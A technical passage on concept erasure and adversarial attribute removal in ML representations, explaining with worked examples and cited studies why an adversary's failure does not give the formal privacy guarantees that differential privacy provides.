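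The table compares the methods on BERT vectors of biographies. The gender column shows the accuracy of nonlinear attackers trained after the erasure. The figures come from two papers with slightly different tests, so small differences mean little.

| Method | Gender | Profession |
|---|---|---|
| No erasure | 99.4% | 80.0% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 150 dimensions | 55.9% | 65.5% |
| LEOPARD, keeping 50 dimensions | 54.1% | 54.1% |
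| Obliviator | about 56% | about 56% |
| Obliviator, trained with profession labels | about 56% | about 61% |
| Simai and colleagues | about 56% | about 74% |
| Constant guess | 53.5% | 33.5% |

These results are good, but they were measured against particular attackers. Simai and colleagues prove that if the edited vector is independent of the attribute in the whole population and the decoder makes no errors, then no attacker can recover the attribute and nothing else is lost. But the first condition is already the protection we want, and they acknowledge that training on a finite sample may not achieve it. Attackers still identified gender 63% of the time on vectors from a small LLaMA model, at a setting that kept profession accuracy at 81%.

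Their theory also assumes that everything worth keeping is unrelated to the attribute. Professions are related to gender, so erasing gender completely must also remove some information about professions.

The accuracy lost through erasure also depends on the sample. Akbari and colleagues found that erasing race from tweets reduced the accuracy of mood predictions more when one racial group had written most of the happy tweets and the other most of the sad ones. A skewed sample gives a biased estimate of how strongly race and mood are related in the population.

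*MANCE* (Avitan, Goldberg and Elazar, 2026) returns to training classifiers as adversaries. Its best version starts with LEACE and a correction for differences in covariance. It then repeatedly trains a neural network to predict the attribute and shifts each vector to weaken that prediction, while keeping the vector close to natural ones. Every eight rounds it starts a new network, which can detect traces of the attribute that the previous network missed. Across 119 settings with text and images, the method gave the best trade-off so far between hiding the attribute and keeping other information. It has no theoretical guarantee, and the evidence for it is how accurately new classifiers predict the attribute on test data.

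### When erasure can be perfect

*Fundamental Limits of Perfect Concept Erasure* (2025) derives a limit on how much information about the original vector X can survive if the edited vector is fully independent of the attribute A. The limit is H(X|A), the uncertainty about X that remains once A is known. For example, if X consists of two fair coin tosses, a and b, and A is their exclusive-or, X contains two bits and knowing A leaves one. Keeping a and dropping b preserves one bit, which reaches the limit.

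The paper's general method matches each vector in one group with an equally likely vector in every other group and gives the matched vectors the same output. This protects both old and new records against every attacker, provided the records come from the same distribution. The method needs a finite set of possible vectors with known probabilities, and no vector may occur in more than one group. If the probabilities don't match, it can still erase the attribute perfectly, but it preserves less of the other information. For real data the probabilities must be estimated, so the guarantee depends on how accurate the estimates are.

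This method also has to identify which group a vector belongs to before it can hide the group, and that may be impossible in practice. Belrose and colleagues point out that a vector could contain the attribute in encrypted form, readable by anyone with the key. An eraser without the key couldn't find the attribute and would have to destroy much of the vector to be safe. They conjecture that no practical method can stop every nonlinear attacker without such damage unless its designers know in detail how the data was generated.

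## Why an adversary's failure does not bound what leaks

LEACE's theorem covers only linear attackers, and the usual evidence for adversarial removal is that particular attackers fail. In Elazar and Goldberg's tweet experiments, the training adversary's accuracy fell to 49.0%, yet a later attacker with the same architecture reached 56.0%. Better attackers would make such tests more reliable, but even a perfect attacker's failure would not guarantee differential privacy, because the test and the guarantee measure different things.

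### A lower bound where privacy needs an upper bound

Let r be the vector that the encoder computes and z the attribute to hide. The true probability of z given the vector is p(z|r), and the adversary's prediction is q(z|r). For any record,

−log q(z|r) = −log p(z|r) + log [p(z|r) / q(z|r)].

Now average over the population. The left side becomes the adversary's log loss, or cross-entropy, L(q). The first term on the right becomes the conditional entropy H(z|r), which is the uncertainty about z that remains for someone who makes perfect use of r. The second becomes the average Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how far the adversary's predictions are from the true probabilities:

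L(q) = H(z|r) + KL(p‖q).

The KL term is never negative, because the average of log(q/p) is at most the logarithm of the average of q/p, and that is at most log 1 = 0. Every adversary's loss is therefore at least H(z|r), as Zhao, Chi and colleagues (2019), in *Trade-offs and Guarantees of Adversarial Representation Learning for Information Obfuscation*, prove. The information that the vector contains about the attribute is I(z; r) = H(z) − H(z|r), so

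I(z; r) ≥ H(z) − L(q).

A privacy guarantee requires an upper bound on how much leaks, but an adversary's loss gives only a lower bound.

For a balanced yes-or-no attribute, H(z) is one bit. An adversary that always predicts 50% has a loss of one bit, so the inequality shows only that the leakage is at least zero, which is true of any vector. In the earlier example of two coin tosses and their exclusive-or, the best logistic regression predicts 50% for everyone. The vector still determines the attribute, so the leakage is a full bit and the adversary's entire loss is KL divergence. The later attacker's 56.0% on the tweets proves only that the leakage is at least about 0.01 bits, and the true figure could be much higher.

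Adversarial training makes the problem worse because it rewards the encoder for any increase in L(q). The encoder can raise L(q) by removing information, which raises H(z|r), or by rearranging the information so that the current adversary predicts badly, which raises the KL term. *Controllable Guarantees for Fair Outcomes via Contrastive Information Estimation* (2021) points out that the KL term can be arbitrarily large when the adversary comes from a restricted class, as it must in practice. In *Learning Controllable Fair Representations* (2018), a related adversarial objective becomes a true upper bound only as the adversary approaches the global optimum.

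*PASS* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested six existing methods for hiding people's gender and identity in motion-sensor recordings while preserving the activity, such as walking. The recordings came from 24 people. The researchers ran labelled recordings through each finished system and trained a new attacker on the outputs. On their scale, 0% is the accuracy of always guessing the most common value, and 100% is the accuracy possible on the original recordings. For gender, the adversaries used to train four of the six systems scored between 0% and 1.3%, but the new attackers scored between 64% and 66% against the same four systems. For identity, the new attackers scored between 31% and 50% against all six.

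### What an average can hide

With a perfect adversary, the KL term is zero, so the loss measures leakage exactly, but only as an average over the population.

Suppose an encoder reveals a balanced yes-or-no attribute for one person in a thousand and nothing about anyone else. The best possible attacker is right about the exposed people and guesses the rest, for an accuracy of

0.001 × 100% + 0.999 × 50% = 50.05%.

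The average leakage is 0.001 bits. A test on 10,000 people has a sampling error of about half a percentage point, ten times the attacker's advantage over guessing. Randomised response that gave an attacker the same 50.05% accuracy would have ε = 0.002, a very strong guarantee for everyone. But the encoder has no finite ε, because an exposed person's output would be impossible if their attribute were different.

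Whether δ can cover the exposure depends on how the encoder selects the people it exposes. If it exposes each person independently with probability 0.001, the output satisfies local differential privacy for the attribute with ε = 0 and δ = 0.001. If it instead exposes people who use a rare dialect word, those people are exposed every time, and no δ below 1 covers them. The attacker's accuracy is 50.05% in both cases.

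A tester can look for people about whom the attacker is confident. In a sample of 10,000, this would find about ten exposed people, all guessed correctly. But it helps only if the sample contains enough exposed people. *Evaluations of Machine Learning Privacy Defenses are Misleading* (Aerni, Zhang and Tramèr, 2024) gives an extreme example for membership inference. Its "name and shame" algorithm publishes a 1 if one particular person is in the training set and a 0 otherwise, which fully exposes that person. Yet in a test on 50,000 records, the share of members an attacker correctly identifies exceeds the share of non-members it wrongly flags by at most 0.002 percentage points. Testing on more records would shrink this gap further, though the person would still be fully exposed.

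The problem also affects real systems. Aerni and colleagues re-examined five defences against membership inference that had no formal privacy guarantee. They adapted the attack to each defence, aimed it at the most vulnerable records, and found about ten times as much leakage as the standard evaluation had found. DP-SGD with too little noise to give a meaningful formal guarantee protected those records better than all five defences, at similar accuracy.

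The differential privacy inequality also contains probabilities, but they come only from the algorithm's random choices. The inequality must hold for every pair of neighbouring datasets, so strong protection for 999 people can't offset weak protection for the thousandth.

Chen and colleagues prove a bound that holds if, for every possible output r, the KL divergence between the true probabilities of z given r and the base rates of z is at most γ. An attacker who uses r correctly then cannot assign z a probability that differs from its base rate by more than √(γ/2). For γ = 0.0002, this limit is one percentage point. However, their training minimises the average divergence over outputs, which does not guarantee that the divergence is small for every output. In the one-in-a-thousand example, the average divergence is 0.0007, but for the exposed people it is 0.69.

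### Averaging over what the attacker might know

Steinke and Ullman's *The Pitfalls of Average-Case Differential Privacy* (2020) explains the danger of relaxing differential privacy by assuming a typical dataset and an attacker who knows little about it. Its example fits label DP closely. Each of n people has d public features and one secret label, all set at random to +1 or −1. An analyst chooses a weight for each feature. A system multiplies each person's secret label by the weighted sum of their features, then publishes the total over all people.

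Noise of about 1,000 can fail to hide a person's label in a dataset of 100 people with a million features each, as in genetic data. Changing one label typically shifts the total by about that much, on the order of √d, if the weights are all +1 or −1 and unrelated to anyone's features. But an attacker who knows Alice's features can use them as the weights. Her contribution is then plus or minus one million, depending on her label, while the other 99 people's contributions together vary by only about 10,000. Noise of 1,000 is too small to hide that difference, so the attacker can infer her label. Full differential privacy would hide her label because it requires noise on the scale of the largest possible change, about a million.

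The data in this example matched the assumptions perfectly, but the assumption about the attacker was wrong. Steinke and Ullman recommend making assumptions about the data when estimating accuracy but not when proving privacy, because nobody can retract a leak after an assumption turns out to be wrong.

It is sometimes reasonable, though, to assume a weaker attacker. *Differential privacy with partial knowledge* (2019) considers a referendum in which an attacker knows 99% of the votes and 100,000 remain unknown. If each unknown vote is equally likely to be yes or no, the number of yes votes among them has a standard deviation of about 158, so the exact result reveals very little about any one of them. These votes stay private without added noise, as long as no attacker learns nearly all of the 100,000.

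### The encoder's output and the encoder's training data

Adversarial removal aims to limit what a vector reveals about the input it came from, while differential privacy in training limits how much the finished model depends on any one training record. An encoder could hide the author's race in the vector for every new tweet while its weights still revealed the race of someone whose tweets helped train it. This could happen because training the adversary requires each training author's race as a label.

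Let A be a deterministic training procedure, and let D and D′ be neighbouring datasets that differ in Alice's race alone. Suppose that they lead to different models. Choose the set S that contains only the model from D. Then

Pr[A(D) ∈ S] = 1 and Pr[A(D′) ∈ S] = 0,

so the definition of differential privacy requires

1 ≤ e^ε · 0 + δ.

No finite ε satisfies the definition unless δ is at least 1, and every algorithm satisfies it when δ = 1. The two models may differ by as little as the sixth decimal place of one weight. An attacker who knows the training procedure and the rest of the data can train both models and check which one matches.

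So a deterministic procedure that satisfies differential privacy for the secret values with δ below 1 must produce the same model for any two neighbouring datasets. Changing one secret value at a time can turn any set of secret values into any other, so the model cannot depend on the secret values at all.

Ordinary training involves some randomness, such as the initial weights and the order of the records. If the attacker knows the random seed, the argument still applies. If not, let S be the set of all models that the procedure could produce from D. If it could produce none of them from D′, the two probabilities are again 1 and 0. Randomness gives a guarantee only if the two sets of possible models overlap enough. DP-SGD ensures this by adding noise scaled to the largest contribution one record can make.

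Without an ε, differential privacy guarantees no protection for Alice's race, as with the exact referendum result, but an actual attacker may still be unable to extract it. Some work on adversarial removal acknowledges this distinction. *RESFL* (2025), which combines adversarial removal with training across many devices, bounds leakage from the representation and states that these bounds "are not (ε,δ)-DP guarantees on the training algorithm".

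A differential privacy guarantee also doesn't ensure that an adversary will fail. Zhao and colleagues trained one of their comparison encoders with DP-SGD on census data at ε = 0.57. The guarantee limits what the encoder reveals about people in the training data, but not what a new person's vector reveals about their gender.

### Two safe releases that are unsafe together

Let s be a secret value, either 0 or 1, and let k be a fair coin toss, also recorded as 0 or 1 and independent of s. One release contains k. Another contains the exclusive-or of k and s, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1 whatever s is. Even a perfect attacker who sees only one release can do no better than guess s. An attacker who sees both can recover s by taking their exclusive-or.

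Encoders can fail in the same way. Suppose one company's encoder outputs whether a tweet has an odd number of letters, and another's outputs the exclusive-or of that bit and the gender suggested by the wording. If men and women each write as many odd-length tweets as even-length ones, each encoder on its own passes every test for gender. Anyone who obtains both outputs for the same tweet can recover the gender the wording suggests.

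*Towards Formalizing the GDPR's Notion of Singling Out* (2019) uses this idea to test a definition of anonymity based on European data protection law. An algorithm satisfies the definition if attackers who see its output do little better than chance at finding a description that fits exactly one record. In the paper's example, one algorithm derives an encryption key from half the records and publishes the key. Another encrypts the last record with the same key and publishes the result. Each algorithm satisfies the definition on its own, but anyone with both outputs can decrypt the last record completely.

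The paper also has a less contrived example with exact counts. A million people each have a record of 40 random yes-or-no columns, and an attacker chooses a condition that each person has a one-in-a-million chance of meeting. About 37% of the time, exactly one person meets it. The attacker gets the count of people who meet the condition, and then, for each of the 40 columns, the count of those who also have a "yes" in that column. Each of these 40 counts is 0 or 1 and reveals one entry of that person's record. A single count satisfies the definition, but the 41 counts together expose someone. Suppressing small counts doesn't help, because an attacker can combine each condition with another that about half the people meet.

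Differential privacy prevents both failures because it treats everyone else's records as known. Once those records are fixed, the key is fixed too, so the encrypted record changes whenever the original does and the algorithm has no finite ε. Exact counts have no finite ε either. When releases do satisfy differential privacy, their ε values add up only if their noise is drawn independently. Two systems that shared a secret coin toss k could each have ε = 0 and still reveal s together.

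### A proof against every attacker, under conditions

The theory of adversarial removal does include a guarantee against unlimited attackers. For a yes-or-no attribute, Zhao and colleagues prove that anyone who guesses it from the vector alone has an error rate of at least

H* / (2 log₂(6/H*)),

where H* is the conditional entropy H(z|r) of the best encoder, in bits. The proof starts from a guess ẑ based on r. The guess can't contain more information about z than r does, so H(z|r) ≤ H(z|ẑ). Anyone who knows ẑ needs only one more fact to work out z, namely whether the guess was wrong, so H(z|ẑ) is at most the entropy of an error with that probability. A high H* therefore forces a high error rate.

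The formula simplifies the last step, which makes the bound somewhat weaker. With H* = 0.9, it guarantees an error rate of at least 16%, while solving for the error rate exactly gives a bound of 32%.

This bound holds however powerful the attacker is, but it has limits. It concerns the average error, so it doesn't protect individuals. For the encoder that exposes one person in a thousand, H* would be 0.999 and the exact version of the bound would guarantee an error rate of at least 48%. The bound also assumes that the attacker has no other information related to the attribute. An attacker with the second release in the coin example violates that assumption.

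The third limit is that nobody knows H* for a real encoder. The theorem uses the true population and an optimal encoder, and it assumes that the task classifier and the adversary can be any function. Zhao and colleagues could not compute H* in their experiments, so they substituted the cross-entropy of the best adversary they found. That number is at least as large as the true conditional entropy, so the guarantee calculated from it may be too high. If the adversary is at chance, the substitution gives H* = 1 even when another attacker could recover the attribute perfectly. All the error rates they measured were consistent with the calculated bounds, but this confirms the bounds only for the attackers they tried.

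Hiding an attribute that is related to the task also reduces accuracy. In the census data that Zhao and colleagues used, 31% of men and 11% of women earned more than $50,000. If a vector is independent of gender, any classifier applied to it must predict a high income equally often for men and women. Its error rates for the two groups must therefore add up to at least 20 percentage points, even if the original data allowed perfect predictions. Zhao and colleagues' theorem also covers partial hiding, but for complete hiding with these figures it gives a weaker lower bound of about two points. *Fundamental Limits and Tradeoffs in Invariant Representation Learning* (2020) shows that the conflict between hiding and accuracy disappears when the task and the attribute are independent.

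Hiding one attribute also leaves the others exposed. In *The Fundamental Limits of Least-Privilege Learning*, Stadler, Kulynych and colleagues (2024) studied whether a vector could be useful for one task and reveal nothing beyond the task's label. They assume that the input never determines the label with certainty, as with judgments about whether a face is smiling. They prove that if the vector raises accuracy on the task from 50% to 80%, a factor of 1.6, it must also raise an attacker's success at inferring some other attribute by a factor of about 1.6 or more, compared with what the label alone reveals.

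The theorem does not identify this attribute, which could be an artificial one. But in Stadler and colleagues' tests on face photographs with 12 labelled attributes, there was always a familiar attribute that leaked more than the vector helped with the task. When they used gradient reversal to hide the attribute that leaked most, an attacker could find another that also leaked more than the vector helped, which they call a "whack-a-mole" effect.

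### Adding noise to the vector

A developer who wants a provable privacy guarantee for the vector itself can limit the size of its entries and add noise. Suppose the vector has 64 numbers, as in the census experiments of Zhao and colleagues, and the encoder clips each to between −1 and 1. Two vectors can then differ by at most 2 in each position, or 128 in total. Adding independent Laplace noise with scale 128/ε to each number gives ε-local differential privacy. This is because moving a vector by a total distance of t changes the probability density of any noisy result by a factor of at most e^(tε/128), which is at most e^ε since t cannot exceed 128.

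The guarantee covers everything in the input, including gender, race and age, against every attacker. It also combines with the guarantees for other releases in the usual way. But it comes entirely from the clipping and the noise, and would be the same for an encoder with random weights. Adversarial training can affect how useful the noisy vector is, but it doesn't change ε. The noise also doesn't protect the records used to train the encoder, which need their own guarantee.

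At ε = 1, the noise in each position has a standard deviation of 181, while the numbers never exceed 1 in size. The guarantee applies to what the developer wants to reveal for the task as well as to what should stay secret. If the task has two equally likely answers, nobody can predict the right one from a single noisy vector with more than 73% accuracy. This helps explain why Zhao and colleagues found that local differential privacy either lost much of the accuracy or left the sensitive attribute exposed. Stadler and colleagues prove that local differential privacy with a given ε limits what the vector reveals beyond the label, for every attribute at once, but the same limit applies to the vector's usefulness for the task.

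Random noise that isn't calibrated in this way may give almost no guarantee. Chen and colleagues' system replaces each recording or photograph with one drawn at random from a pool of 4,096 training examples. It chooses example x′ for input x with probability proportional to e^(c/0.01), where c is a similarity score between −1 and 1. Changing the input can multiply this expression by up to e^200, and the sum that turns it into a probability can change by the same factor. The formula therefore guarantees local differential privacy only with ε = 400, which is useless in practice. In their tests, new attackers scored 0% for both gender and identity on the motion data. On photographs of celebrities, they scored 4.9% for gender, compared with 83% or more against the earlier methods. These results are much better, but they again show only that particular attackers failed.

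### Inferences that differential privacy allows

Label DP and feature DP do not solve the problem that adversarial removal addresses, because differential privacy by design allows inferences from general patterns. A network trained with full DP to predict race from tweets could still infer Alice's race from a new tweet.

Making ε smaller doesn't prevent this inference unless the noise also destroys the general pattern. Protecting the race column doesn't prevent it either, since Alice's text is available when the company uses the network. Limiting what the company can infer requires changing what it receives from her, for example by adding noise to her vector or removing information from it. Adversarial removal removes information, and in the tweet experiments it made race harder for the later attacker to predict. This is useful evidence that less leaks to that attacker, but it doesn't limit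 what other attackers could infer.
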